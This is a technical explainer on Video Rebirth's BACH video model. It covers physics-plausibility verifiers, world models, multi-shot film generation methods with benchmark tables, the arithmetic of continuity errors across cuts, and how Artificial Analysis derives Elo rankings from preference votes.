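Video Rebirth also credits PNA with physical realism. The ordinary flow-matching loss rewards the network for matching its training videos and contains no physics, so a cup that sinks slightly into a table may add very little error if the colours are right. Researchers have tried several ways to supply the missing physics.

The most direct approach is to run a simulation and make the generator follow it. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) describes PhysGen, which takes the paths of objects from a rigid-body simulation. This works only for what the simulator can model, so a rigid-body simulator can handle a falling cup but not the coffee that spills out of it.

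Developers can also change the training. They can train further on videos chosen for their physics, or add a penalty P to the usual loss L:

L′ = L + λ·P

P measures how badly a video breaks a rule, and λ sets how much the violation counts. Preference training needs no explicit rule. The developers collect pairs of videos, label the more plausible one in each pair, and train the network to make that kind of video more likely.

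A verifier judges a generator's videos without changing the generator. In the simplest version, the generator makes several videos and the verifier picks the best. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), most verifiers use a large multimodal language model, a video diffusion model that estimates how likely a video is, or an encoder trained on video. *GEOPHYS* uses a smaller image encoder with no video training. It tracks how the encoder's description of the scene changes from frame to frame and looks for signs of an implausible event in the shape of the path these changes trace.

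Models built to understand video can help too. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting compressed representations of missing parts of videos, and it can often tell possible events from impossible ones. WMReward uses it to steer a generator during sampling. A developer could also use such a model in training, by rewarding the generator for internal features that resemble those of the video-understanding model.

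Tang and colleagues wanted a verifier that uses less compute and works before a video is finished. They attached a network of roughly a million parameters to the middle layers of an existing diffusion transformer and trained it on videos people had labelled as plausible or implausible. Their system starts four videos at once, drops the two lowest-scoring after 20 of the 50 denoising steps, and drops one more after 30. Video Rebirth's researchers used early elimination to select videos for general quality in *Through the PRISM*, so the company could probably build a similar filter for physics, whatever PNA turns out to be.

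On the open model CogVideoX-2B, this took 490 seconds per video, compared with 778 seconds for finishing all four and then choosing. Both methods scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. Eliminating videos at random scored 0.490, so the verifier itself added about 0.025. The unaided model's official score was 0.370, but a random choice among four videos is no better on average than a single attempt, so most of the difference between 0.370 and 0.515 probably comes from differences in how the scores were obtained.

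The team had a stronger result when it used the verifier to steer. The system calculates which small change to the unfinished latent would raise the verifier's estimate r that the video is plausible, and adds that change to the step. Written in the flow-matching notation used earlier, a step becomes roughly:

new z = z + (1/50)·v(z, t, c) + w·∇ log r(z)

Here ∇ log r(z) is the direction in which the estimate rises fastest, and w sets the strength of the steering. On CogVideoX-5B, choosing among videos barely raised the score (0.363 to 0.365), but choosing and steering together raised it to 0.496. Preference training on the same model reached 0.475. On the stronger Wan 2.1, choosing raised the score from 0.569 to 0.612, and steering added nothing. A method that helps a weak generator may do little for a good one, which is a reason for caution when a company credits a single technique for the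 realism of its videos.

### What the physics tests measure

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of this kind, with 18 categories of about 70 prompts each. For most of the physics categories, a vision-language model answers questions about the video, such as whether an object floats when it should. The benchmark measures identity with ArcFace similarity. The table gives selected scores, in per cent.

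| | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 | Sora | Kling 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanics | 76.1 | 80.8 | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| Materials | 64.4 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| Heat and changes of state | 56.5 | 67.1 | 43.4 | 59.5 |
| Same geometry from every angle | 43.8 | 21.8 | 58.2 | 64.4 |
| Actions have their proper effect | 34.5 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 38.5 |
| Identity of people | 75.7 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 72.0 |

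A single score for "physics" would hide how uneven CogVideoX-1.5's results are. It scored best on mechanics, materials and heat, but by far the worst on geometry. It also scored worst on human anatomy, at 59.7%, while the others all scored at least 86%.

The prompts may also explain much of the high scores for mechanics. A language model rewrote them for every system except Sora, which has its own internal method. If the rewritten prompt describes the ice shrinking while white vapour rises from it, a video model can pass by following that description. Zheng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest that matching the text may be a bigger obstacle than physical reasoning.

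All four models had more trouble with everyday actions, scoring below 40%. People in the videos bit into food that stayed whole, moved their legs without getting anywhere, or drew a knife through an object that did not split. Such errors may matter more to an advertiser than a mistake about a liquid's boiling point, since most viewers would notice if a biscuit stayed whole after a bite.

These four models all date from before March 2025, and the best generators of late 2026 are much stronger. *PersonaShot* gives a partial view of newer systems by testing physical continuity between shots. Seedance scored 0.928 for keeping objects in the right state (a half-empty cup stays half empty after a cut), 0.947 for keeping sizes consistent and 0.778 for keeping people and objects in the right positions. LTX-2.3 scored 0.832, 0.857 and 0.677 on the same measures. Both systems scored lowest on position.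 Because these tests measure only continuity, a model could do well on them and still show coffee pouring in a physically wrong way. BACH has no published score on *VBench-2.0*, PhyGenBench or *PersonaShot*.

### From video to a world model

In the TechNode Global statement, Liu called video generation "the most direct pathway" to interactive world models, but said the industry had not yet worked out its scaling laws, the rules that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. In its launch announcement, Video Rebirth said it was developing a world model with unlimited duration, real-time rendering and full user interactivity.

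He told Forbes in June 2026, in the article Karmi translated, that such a model would understand its surroundings and simulate what happens next, much as a person uses common sense to predict outcomes. He predicted that within three years, by about mid-2029, Video Rebirth would prove that the physical world can be simulated in real time.

There is a good argument that learning to generate video well may give a company much of a world model as a by-product. To continue a video of a cup sliding towards the edge of a table, a model has to show the cup falling, and to do this for any cup and table it needs something that works like knowledge of gravity. Video also exists in enormous quantities and shows far more of the physical world than text describes.

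But the two kinds of model answer different questions. A video generator draws a whole video x that fits a request c, so it learns a distribution p(x | c). A world model for a robot or a game has to predict the next state s of a scene after an action a:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A BACH user gives all the instructions before generation starts and receives a finished film. The user can't change the scene partway through, for example by knocking over a chair.

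Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, made this objection in an interview with the technology journalist Dong Yuqing (2026), *对话智源王仲远*. He said that a video model can produce a herd of flying pigs, and that a robot with such a model for a brain might conclude that it could run up walls. In his view, a world model must get the physics right, link actions to their effects, stay consistent over long periods and work in unfamiliar settings. His academy is developing a world model, so he has a stake in the distinction between the two. In one of its demonstrations, a clock leaves the scene and later returns showing the correct time, which is a good test because nothing on screen shows the time while the clock is gone.

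Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-founder of the world-model company World Labs, also divides world models by use. Her categories, as summarised by Fortune (2026), are renderers, which make convincing pictures; simulators, which represent a world's physical structure faithfully; and planners. She considers renderers currently the most commercially viable but unreliable for teaching robots. BACH is a renderer by this definition. In November 2025, Li thought generative models, including her company's Marble, still imitated patterns in their training data rather than calculating forces (Zhang Xinyue, 2025). She expected progress in physical reasoning within five years.

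The best-known evidence for that view came from Kang and co-authors in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained video diffusion models on simple two-dimensional scenes from a physics simulator, with controlled quantities such as speed, mass and size. Larger models still failed on basic mechanics outside the range of their training, where they imitated the closest case they had seen. For example, a model trained only on balls moving at medium or high speed might speed up a slow ball to match the nearest example, instead of keeping it slow as a model that had learned the law of motion would.

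Later work has complicated this picture. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined the generators' internal states instead of judging the videos they produced. They took real or simulated clips, some physically possible and some impossible, and ran each generator backwards from the clip to noise in 100 steps, recording its internal states. Then they trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of those states, to tell the possible clips from the impossible ones.

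The probe was right 81.3% of the time on average with the smallest Wan model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and 71.4% of the time with V-JEPA 2, a model designed for understanding video. The same kind of probe did no better than chance on the compressed latent before the transformer had processed it. The information about plausibility therefore appears inside the transformer, although nobody trained it to recognise physics. Esmati and colleagues could also read physical quantities from the networks' states in scenes from Kang's simulator. Some physical failures in generated videos may therefore come from how the network uses this information, rather than from its absence.

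This gives Liu's case limited support, because the probe learned from some clips in a laboratory set and classified the rest, so it did not have to cope with very different scenes. Tang and colleagues used a harder set, AI-generated videos with human labels, and found weaker signals. With seven generators' videos pooled, the chance that a plausible video scored higher than an implausible one was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. For individual generators, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.71. Some of the difference may come from method, since Tang and colleagues added noise to the videos, which Esmati and colleagues argue takes the network away from the states it passes through in normal generation. The networks contain more physical information than their videos suggest, but Kang's central objection remains. Neither experiment shows a model applying a law correctly beyond its training range, and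 Esmati and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Huberman and co-authors that found the same failure as Kang's.

Speed is the easier half of Liu's forecast. At 24 frames a second, a system has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame, and it has to produce them in order because later frames depend on what the user does. A generator in which every part of the video attends to every other part has to finish the whole clip before it can show the beginning. Other companies had solved much of this before Liu made his forecast. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 responds to its user in real time at 720p and 24 frames a second and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Israeli company Decart generates video fast enough to match a user's actions frame by frame.

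A real-time, interactive video model from Video Rebirth by 2029 is therefore quite plausible. Showing that it simulates the physical world would require much more, such as testing its predictions about objects and forces outside its training data against what really happens. Liu has not said which physical laws the model must follow, how accurately, or in what kinds of scene, so the company could declare success with a fast renderer that a robotics engineer would not trust.

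## Making a 30-second film from a list of shots

Montage turns a user's reference images and list of shots into one finished film with sound. Video Rebirth has not explained how Montage does this.

Competing products leave different amounts of work to the user. Runway's help page *Multi-Shot Video* describes a tool that plans up to five connected shots from a single prompt. Kaiber's *Create multi-shot videos from text with Multishot Master* describes a tool for which the user writes a prompt for each shot and sets its number of frames. Montage users also describe each shot, but the launch announcement doesn't mention whether they can set a shot's length or replace one bad shot and keep the rest.

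The four main published methods for making a film from a list of shots are chaining clips, extending a scene, animating one key picture per shot, and generating all the shots together. They differ mainly in how much of the film the model can use when generating each shot.

PixVerse proposed testing BACH with a 30-second product advertisement made of seven shots, lasting 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4 and 3 seconds. The version below keeps those lengths and the general plan, but uses the woman in the yellow raincoat and a leakproof travel cup.

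| Shot | Time | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–3 s | The woman comes into the café with a leaking paper cup |
| 2 | 3–7 s | Close-up of coffee running over her fingers |
| 3 | 7–12 s | A green steel cup stands on the counter, label towards the camera |
| 4 | 12–18 s | The barista fills the steel cup and the woman closes the lid |
| 5 | 18–23 s | She sits by the window with the cup, relieved, in warmer light |
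| 6 | 23–27 s | The cup lies on its side in her bag and nothing leaks |
| 7 | 27–30 s | The cup stands above the brand name |

The woman's face disappears at the first cut and returns nine seconds later, and several of the methods handle that gap poorly.

### Chaining and extending clips

Clip chaining passes only the last frame of one clip on to the next, while scene extension usually passes on several.

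*SkyReels-V4* handles both with a mask. The model receives the known frames together with the noisy latent, and the mask M tells it which frames are known:

M = 1 for the first k frames, and M = 0 for the rest

Chaining is the case where k = 1. A single frame doesn't show whether the woman is lifting her cup or putting it down, so the movement may change direction at the join. With a larger k, the model can continue the movement.

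Neither method naturally produces a cut, because the new footage starts from the old picture. If the user chains from the end of shot 1, the second clip opens on the woman in the doorway, and the camera has to travel to her fingers. To get a cut, the user must first make a new starting picture.

The model also gets visual information only from the supplied frames. At the end of shot 3, these show a steel cup on a counter. When the woman returns in shot 4, the model has only a written description of her, so it may well generate somebody else, and a few extra frames of the cup would not prevent this.

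Small faults also carry over from one shot to the next. In *Long Context Tuning for Video Generation*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that visual errors spread and grew along the sequence when their model built each new shot on clean copies of earlier ones. They reduced the problem by mixing 10% to 50% noise into the earlier shots. Much of the detail survived at 50% noise, but only the overall structure survived at 90%. The noise hides small faults, but also some of the detail that the next shot should match.

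Extension works better for a single long take. Guo and colleagues extended one shot to about a minute in ten-second pieces. If the agency accepted a version in which the camera follows the woman from the door to the window, three pieces would be enough.

Software can present this whole process to the user as one step. Magic Hour (2026), for example, announced a service that turns a prompt into an ordered shot plan, generates short segments with Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3.1, and assembles them into a video of up to 60 seconds. Montage's one-step interface therefore does not show that BACH generates the whole film at once.

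### One key picture for each shot

Another approach starts with still pictures. For the advertisement, an image model makes seven, one per shot, in which the woman, the cup and the café are meant to look the same. A video model then animates each picture for the required number of seconds, and software joins the clips.

This guarantees a cut between each picture and the next. It also suits how agencies work, since a client can approve seven cheap stills before anyone pays for video. If shot 5 goes wrong, the user can animate only that picture again.

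The method fails when something important is missing from the key picture. Suppose shot 3 opens on the steel cup and the camera tilts up to the woman. The video model has a picture of the cup but none of her, so her face may not match the other shots. Guo and colleagues call this the "reappearance" issue. A second picture for the end of the shot would help, and SkyReels-V4 accepts one. *STAGE* replaces the sparse key pictures with a more structured, predicted storyboard.

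Movement can also differ between shots, because the model animates each picture independently. The woman might walk briskly in one shot and stroll in the next, or the shake of a handheld camera might disappear between shots.

The still pictures can be wrong too. In one test in *HoloCine* (2025), the second shot called for a medium close-up of a woman looking pensive, but both key-picture systems tested showed her with a boy in a wider shot. One of them, IC-LoRA, makes only three pictures at a time, according to Guo and colleagues, so the seven-shot advertisement would need three batches that match one another.

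In a user study, Guo and colleagues compared their own method, which generates the shots together, with two key-picture systems and a system that works from character and background pictures. Their method had an average rank of 3.79, where 4 is best, against 2.50 for the better key-picture system. But its automatic score for picture quality was lower, at 67.4 against 74.0. The researchers had told participants to give consistency between shots more weight than appearance, so the study doesn't establish which films people would prefer to watch.

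### Generating all the shots together

Guo and colleagues started with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter video model that made one shot at a time. They put the text and video tokens of every shot in a scene into one sequence and applied attention across the whole sequence. While the model removes noise from the raincoat in shot 5, it can draw on the raincoat in shot 1, and vice versa, without having to finish either shot first.

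The team gave each shot its own range of position codes to keep the shots distinct, and placed each shot's text just before its video. They trained the model on about 500,000 film and television scenes, averaging five shots each, and roughly a million single-shot videos divided into consecutive segments. The model can handle up to nine shots, so the seven-shot advertisement would fit.

During training, each shot received its own noise level. This lets a user keep some shots nearly free of noise while the model generates another. For example, an agency could keep six good shots and regenerate only the one by the window, with the model using the other six as context.

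Attention across a whole scene is expensive, as the earlier figures for a 30-second video showed. HoloCine, built on the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, uses full attention within each shot, but between shots it uses only a small summary, such as the tokens of each shot's first frame. The saving for the advertisement is easy to estimate. With full attention, the number of comparisons is proportional to the square of the length:

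30² = 900

With attention only inside the shots, it is:

3² + 4² + 5² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 136

Each shot also needs the first latent frame of each of the other six shots. A latent frame covers four video frames, or 4/30 of a second at 30 frames a second, so these add 30 × 6 × (4/30) = 24. The total is 160, or about 18% of the original 900.

HoloCine tested this on a smaller, 5-billion-parameter version. Similarity between shots was 0.723 with both full and sparse attention. Cut accuracy, which covers both the number of cuts and their timing, rose from 0.89 with full attention to 0.97 with sparse attention, possibly because full attention lets the picture from one shot influence the next too strongly. When the connection between shots was removed altogether, an old man in one of the films changed identity from shot to shot, yet the average similarity score only fell to 0.676. The score is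 therefore not much use for fine comparisons.

HoloCine trained on 400,000 film and television sequences of up to 60 seconds and 13 shots. In one of its videos, a blue magnet in the background disappears and returns in the same place, although the prompt doesn't emphasize it. But the model's frames are only 480 × 832 pixels, about a fifth of the pixels in a 1080p frame. The team also reports a failure that would ruin the café advertisement. The first shot shows an empty glass, and in the second someone pours water into it. In the third the glass is empty again, because the model matched it to its earlier appearance instead of showing the water.

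### Matching each instruction to its shot

Simply pasting all seven descriptions into one prompt for an ordinary video model doesn't produce cuts, as *ShotAdapter* (2025) explains. The HoloCine team tried it with the original Wan2.2 and got a single, static shot.

The cause is partly the training data. Developers of ordinary video models usually split films at every cut and train on the pieces, so very few cuts remain in the data, as Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MSBench*.

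Guo and colleagues and the HoloCine team both use a prompt with two levels. A global prompt describes the characters, the setting and the story. Each shot then has its own prompt, which refers to "Character 1" instead of repeating a vague phrase such as "the woman". HoloCine also restricts which words each shot can use. If Qᵢ holds the queries from shot i, they can draw only on the global text and that shot's own text:

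Attention(Qᵢ, [KV_global, KVᵢ])

Here KV stands for the keys and values of the text tokens. The tokens for the window scene can use "relieved, in warmer light", but those for the doorway cannot. Without this restriction, the smaller HoloCine model scored 0.63 for cut accuracy, compared with 0.97 for the complete design.

The restriction also helps place the cuts, because the text changes abruptly at each boundary. Guo and colleagues put a "[SHOT CUT]" mark in the text before each new shot. Without the mark, their model continues the current shot. *MultiShotMaster* (2026), the system behind Kaiber's tool, changes the position codes at each boundary. This reduced its transition deviation, a measure of how far the cuts are from where they were planned, from 4.68 to 1.72.

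Compression limits how precisely a cut can be placed. If each latent frame covers four video frames, the advertisement's first cut, after frame 90, falls in the middle of a latent frame, as do the cuts at 7, 23 and 27 seconds. HoloCine rounds its cuts to the latent grid, which could move one of these by two video frames. Few viewers would notice, but an editor who wants the cut exactly on a drumbeat might. A developer can avoid the rounding by compressing each shot separately.

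Reference images need similar control. The woman's portrait is useful in shot 4, but in shot 3, where the script includes only the steel cup, it might make her appear beside it. *CineWeaver* (2026) routes each reference image to the shots that need it. Montage accepts pictures of both people and places, so it probably has to solve the same problem, whichever method it uses.

### Films that need several passes

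A model can generate only a limited number of seconds in one pass. *CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this span a window and presents a system that generates a long film window by window. The limit in its main test was seven seconds. At that limit, the advertisement needs five windows: one for shots 1 and 2, one each for shots 3, 4 and 5, and one for shots 6 and 7.

A language model first writes a storyboard listing every character, object and place, along with what each character wears and holds. Ordinary code then carries these details from one shot to the next. If the woman takes off her raincoat in shot 4, the instructions for shot 5 describe her without it. This is useful because people leave a lot out of shot lists. In the CaT-Movie tests, shot lists omitted about half of the visible conditions at the start of each shot and two-thirds of the objects people held.

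The storyboard also determines which earlier frames the model receives. For each returning character, the code looks for a frame from after her last change of appearance, preferably a close view of her without other characters. If two frames are equally good, it takes the earlier one. When Lu and colleagues used the most recent shots instead, character consistency fell by 9.3 percentage points. Much of the loss came from frames in which the model had already redrawn the character slightly wrong, because the next window copied the mistake.

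The references must also go to the right shots. When every shot could use every recalled frame, the system made only 87% of the cuts to shots that didn't include the characters in those frames, compared with 97% otherwise. In nearly all the failures, it copied the framing of an old picture.

Lu and colleagues tested eight systems on 92 stories with six to twelve shots each. The table gives the share of checks that six of the systems passed. A planned cut counts only if the camera moves to a new view.

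| System and method | Planned cuts | Characters | Objects | Lasting changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan2.2, each shot separately | 99.6% | 22.7% | 27.5% | 70.1% |
| StoryDiffusion, key pictures | 82.5% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| StoryMem, memory of earlier frames | 71.9% | 63.1% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| MultiShotMaster, shots together | 99.0% | 53.8% | 25.4% | 58.7% |
| HoloCine, shots together | 96.7% | 51.7% | 51.2% | 69.1% |
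| CaT-Movie, several windows with a storyboard | 97.4% | 65.1% | 49.7% | 78.5% |

CaT-Movie's team designed both the system and the test, so its first place is less informative than the pattern among the other systems. Its lead over HoloCine in the overall average was also too small to be statistically significant. Systems that work on each shot separately make clean cuts but don't keep the characters consistent. StoryMem keeps them more consistent, partly because it copies earlier framing, which it did at 114 of 674 planned changes of view.

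This copying can inflate a benchmark's consistency score. If the camera never leaves the woman's face, the "two" shots score very well because they look so similar. *CineMem* (2026) raises the same objection to similarity scores. Lu and colleagues therefore counted any consistency check as failed if it depended on a cut that was missing. Without this rule, StoryMem would have beaten every other system by at least 15 points in consistency.

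HoloCine and MultiShotMaster also did much better when a character returned within the same window, passing 62% to 83% of the checks. When the character returned in a different window, they passed only 28% and 30%, even if just three to ten seconds had gone by.

BACH's results may therefore depend on whether Montage generates all 30 seconds in one pass. This is possible, since Lu and colleagues report that ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 does it. But MindStudio reported a six-second limit for ordinary BACH requests at launch, which would also be consistent with a system that joins short segments. An outsider could look for the joins by generating many Montage films with the same woman in every shot and recording when her face changes. If the changes cluster around the same few moments however the user arranges the shots, BACH probably works in segments. An even spread would be weaker evidence for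 a single pass, because a good memory system could hide the joins.

### How well current systems follow a script

MSBench tests whether a system follows a written script that specifies exact times, camera directions and transition types. Huang and colleagues gave 14 systems short scripts for videos of 4, 8 or 15 seconds. They did not test BACH, and their longest videos are half as long as the advertisement.

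Seedance 2.0 led on the shorter scripts with 79.6 out of 100, just ahead of MiniMax H3, an open model, with 78.9. On the 15-second scripts, H3 led 79.5 to 79.2. The overall ranking agreed well with human preferences (a correlation of 0.87). Visual beauty had almost no correlation with the overall score across the systems (0.08), so an attractive sample reel is little evidence that a system can follow a shot list.

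Some systems cut mainly when the location changes. In scripts that stay in one place, six of the 14 systems made a smaller share of the requested cuts, by 13 to 47 percentage points. The other eight, including Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, showed no significant difference. When Huang and colleagues rewrote some scripts to move the second shot somewhere else, three of the weaker systems changed shots more often. The café advertisement would be hard for a system that cuts mainly when the location changes, because almost all of it happens in one room.

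The systems also often produced the wrong type of transition. When asked for a dissolve, in which one picture gradually fades into the next, they produced one only 28.5% of the time and made a hard cut 45.9% of the time. Kling 3.0 made the right number of shots in 95% of its videos, but it replaced more than 90% of gradual transitions with hard cuts. An agency that wants a dissolve into the final brand name may still have to add it in an editing program.

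The systems followed ordinary camera directions more often than unusual ones. Among the shots they produced, they followed requests for an eye-level view 76% of the time and a static camera 74% of the time. They followed requests for a tracking shot, in which the camera moves along with the subject, 27% of the time and a tilted angle 14% of the time. BACH's marketing stresses unusual camera work, so tracking shots and tilted angles would be good directions to test.

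Longer scripts are harder too. General-purpose multi-shot systems produced the right number of shots in 81% of videos for the easiest scripts, but only 60% for the hardest. Specialist research systems stayed near 90%, probably because they receive the length of each shot as an input. If Montage works only from a written description, it also has to infer the timing.

### Checking the six cuts

A reviewer should first check that each cut exists, comes at the right time and switches to a new view. If it does, the reviewer can then check whether the shots before and after it match.

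| Cut | Next picture | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | Her fingers | The sleeve is yellow and wet, and she is holding the same paper cup |
| 7 s | The steel cup | The counter and light belong to the same café, and the label is correct |
| 12 s | Filling the cup | The woman has the same face as at the door, and the cup has kept its shape |
| 18 s | By the window | The lid is still closed, her clothes match, and the mood and light have changed as requested |
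| 23 s | Inside the bag | The cup is the same size as before, with its lid on and no coffee around it |
| 27 s | The brand name | The cup matches the product photograph, and the lettering is readable |

The reviewer should compare every shot with the original reference images and with the first appearance of each person or object, as well as with the shot before. If each shot is compared only with the one before, the cup's green could shift slightly at every cut and end up a different colour, though no single change looks wrong.

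PixVerse suggests scoring each aspect of a film from 1 to 5, but rejecting any film that fails on product accuracy, rights or brand safety, whatever its other scores. A film might still be usable if the woman's hair changes a little, but not if it misspells the brand name.

### How errors add up

Suppose each cut keeps continuity with probability 0.9, and that the six cuts are independent. The chance that the whole film succeeds is:

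0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

So a system that gets nine cuts out of ten right would still make at least one bad cut in nearly half of its films. For 90% of its films to have no bad cuts, it would have to get each cut right about 98.3% of the time.

Real errors are not independent. If the woman's face changes in one chained clip, the change carries over to the next. One wrong shot can also break two cuts, since it matches neither the shot before nor the shot after. In a system that works in windows, errors are more common at the boundaries between windows. The difficulty also depends on the request, since a woman facing the camera in even light is easier to keep consistent than one who keeps turning away in the rain.

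With the same 90% for each cut, the result for the whole film could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 90% if all the failures happen in the same few films, and 40% if no film ever has more than one. As an example in between, suppose half of all scripts are easy, with a 98% success rate per cut, and half are hard, with 82%. The average per cut is still 90%, but the share of good films is:

(0.98⁶ + 0.82⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.59

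An average per cut is therefore a poor guide to how many usable films a customer will get. A more useful figure would be the share of complete films without a serious error, which Video Rebirth could publish separately for easy and difficult scripts.

Errors also lead to more regeneration if the user can't redo a single shot. In the independent case, a user who has to regenerate the entire film needs 1.9 attempts on average, or about 13 shots. A user who checks each shot before moving on, and repeats only the bad ones, needs 1 + 6/0.9, or about 7.7 shots. If Montage can't replace one shot, the extra generation offsets part of the labour it saves in editing.

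### Adding the sound

Older systems usually generate the pictures first, then use another model to add sound to fit the finished video. The user can settle the edit before adding sound, but the SkyReels team says such systems often produce bad timing and speech that doesn't match the lips.

SkyReels-V4 generates picture and sound together in linked branches, so a sound can influence the picture as well as follow it. The branches divide time differently, with five seconds taking up 21 latent frames in the video branch and 218 tokens in the sound branch. The team multiplies the sound tokens' positions by 21/218 to put both on the same scale. If the lid clicks shut three seconds into a clip, the click is near sound token 131. Its adjusted position is about 12.6, which is also where three seconds falls in the video.

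The captions mark speech, singing, sound effects and background music separately. For the advertisement, a user of such a system could ask for a voice-over, gentle piano, and the click of the lid. The click has to come at one moment in shot 4, but the piano and the rain should continue across all six cuts. A system that makes a separate soundtrack for each shot would have to join the soundtracks without an audible break.

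Changing a shot afterwards can disturb the sound again. When a user edits part of a video in SkyReels-V4, the sound branch generates new audio for the result. If an agency replaced the window scene, the voice or music might therefore change too, and the agency would need to check the whole soundtrack.

Video Rebirth says BACH makes sound "alongside the visual output in the same workflow", which could describe either approach. A voice-over would be a weak test of which one BACH uses, because nobody's lips have to match it. It would be a better test if the woman spoke to the barista on screen and continued her sentence after the cut.

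## What sixth place on Artificial Analysis measured

Video Rebirth's launch release, published by Tirto as *Video Rebirth Launches BACH, an AI Video Engine*, ranks BACH 1.0 Preview "#6 in the world upon debut". The ranking covers one task, generating silent video from a written prompt. People compared pairs of videos and chose the one they preferred, and BACH won often enough to enter in sixth place. The test did not cover BACH's soundtrack or its use of character photographs.

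### From votes to a score

Artificial Analysis draws a prompt from a fixed set and shows an evaluator two videos that different models made from it. The evaluator picks one without knowing which models made them. The left and right positions are random, so an evaluator who tends to favour one side doesn't help any one model. These are the current rules in Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, and PixVerse described the same kind of comparison in May 2026.

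If the prompt describes a woman in a yellow raincoat entering a café, one video may have better rain and the other a better face. The vote records which video the person preferred, but not why or by how much.

Artificial Analysis then fits all the votes at once with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each video generator a strength p, and the chance that generator i beats generator j is:

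pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A generator with twice its rival's strength should therefore win two votes out of three. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses each strength as a score R, with p = 10^(R/400). Putting this into the first formula gives:

expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's score − own score)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Only the gap between two scores matters, so Artificial Analysis could add 500 points to every model's score without changing any prediction.

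To see how the fit works, suppose models A, B and C meet in pairs, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. Taken separately, the first two results would put A about 70 points ahead of B and B about 70 ahead of C. A would then be about 140 points ahead of C and should have won 69 votes against it, not 60. The fitted ratings are a compromise, with 47 points between A and B and another 47 between B and C. With those gaps, A would be expected to win about 57 votes against B and 63 against C, which matches its actual total of 120.

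The method therefore gives each model one score, even when that score doesn't quite match its results against every rival. A generator that makes good faces might do unusually well against one rival and badly against another. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who studied chatbot rankings, criticise standard Elo ratings for leaving out such relationships between competitors.

Chess-style Elo also has a problem that Artificial Analysis avoids. It updates the scores after every game:

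new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

Whoever runs an Elo ranking chooses K, and a large K makes recent games count for more. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (Michigan Engineering, 2025) describes a University of Michigan study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on such settings. The Bradley-Terry method has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the best option for large datasets in which each model has a similar number of comparisons, though it still needs many votes. Jason Mars, one of the researchers, warned that a new model may beat a "grandmaster" without being the best.

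### The table of 9 May 2026

PixVerse copied the top of the silent list two days after BACH's launch. The last column below applies the Elo formula to the scores.

| Place | Model | Score | 95% interval | Votes | BACH's expected share against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | HappyHorse-1.0 (Alibaba) | 1,355 | ±10 | 8,343 | 32% |
| 2 | Seedance 2.0, 720p (ByteDance) | 1,272 | ±8 | 8,665 | 44% |
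| 3 | Kling 3.0, 1080p (Kuaishou) | 1,250 | ±9 | 5,804 | 47% |
| 4 | Kling 3.0 Omni, 1080p (Kuaishou) | 1,234 | ±9 | 5,226 | 49% |
| 5 | Grok Imagine (xAI) | 1,233 | ±8 | 6,198 | 49% |
| 6 | BACH 1.0 Preview (Video Rebirth) | 1,227 | ±10 | 3,659 | – |

PixVerse is a competitor and had no reason to inflate BACH's score. The rest of its table also agrees closely with Artificial Analysis's own figures. About a month later, Artificial Analysis's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* included a summary of the silent list. The same five models led it, all within two points of their May scores. The summary stops at fifth place, so it can't be used to check BACH's score.

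*BACH AI Debuts* (Flores, 2026) also lists BACH in sixth place, but with 1,223 points to Kling 3.0 Omni's 1,224. The difference from PixVerse's figures is normal because scores change as votes arrive. All the models' scores are calculated together, so votes between two other models can also change BACH's score. Artificial Analysis now recalculates the scores every hour. BACH's expected share of the votes against Kling 3.0 Omni is 49.9% with Flores's figures and 49.0% with PixVerse's.

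BACH's place also depends on which other models are listed. *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026) reports that the research model SkyReels-V4 was third on 8 April with 1,245 points, but it is missing from PixVerse's table a month later. If it had stayed with that score, BACH would have been seventh.

### How firm sixth place was

BACH trailed the leader, HappyHorse-1.0, by 128 points, a gap large enough that HappyHorse-1.0 should win about two out of three votes between them. Each score had a margin of error of 10 points, so the gap had a margin of about 14, which puts BACH's expected share of the votes between 31% and 34%.

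BACH was much closer to fourth place. It was 7 points behind Kling 3.0 Omni, with a margin of error of about 13 points on that gap, so it could have been anywhere from 20 points behind to 6 points ahead. Artificial Analysis gave BACH a plausible rank of 4th to 12th. The range extends as low as 12th because several models below BACH on the list were also too close to separate from it.

BACH's margin of error depends mostly on the number of votes. If a model wins about half of 3,659 votes, chance alone makes its share uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way. At that win rate, 1.6 points is about 11 Elo points, close to the published margin of 10.

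This calculation treats every vote as independent, and so does Artificial Analysis, which warns that its intervals "may be slightly narrow" if votes from one person or on one prompt are correlated. For example, an evaluator who dislikes a model's characteristic colours may vote against it again and again. Suppose each person cast 20 of BACH's votes, and any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.05. The variance would then be higher by a factor of:

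1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

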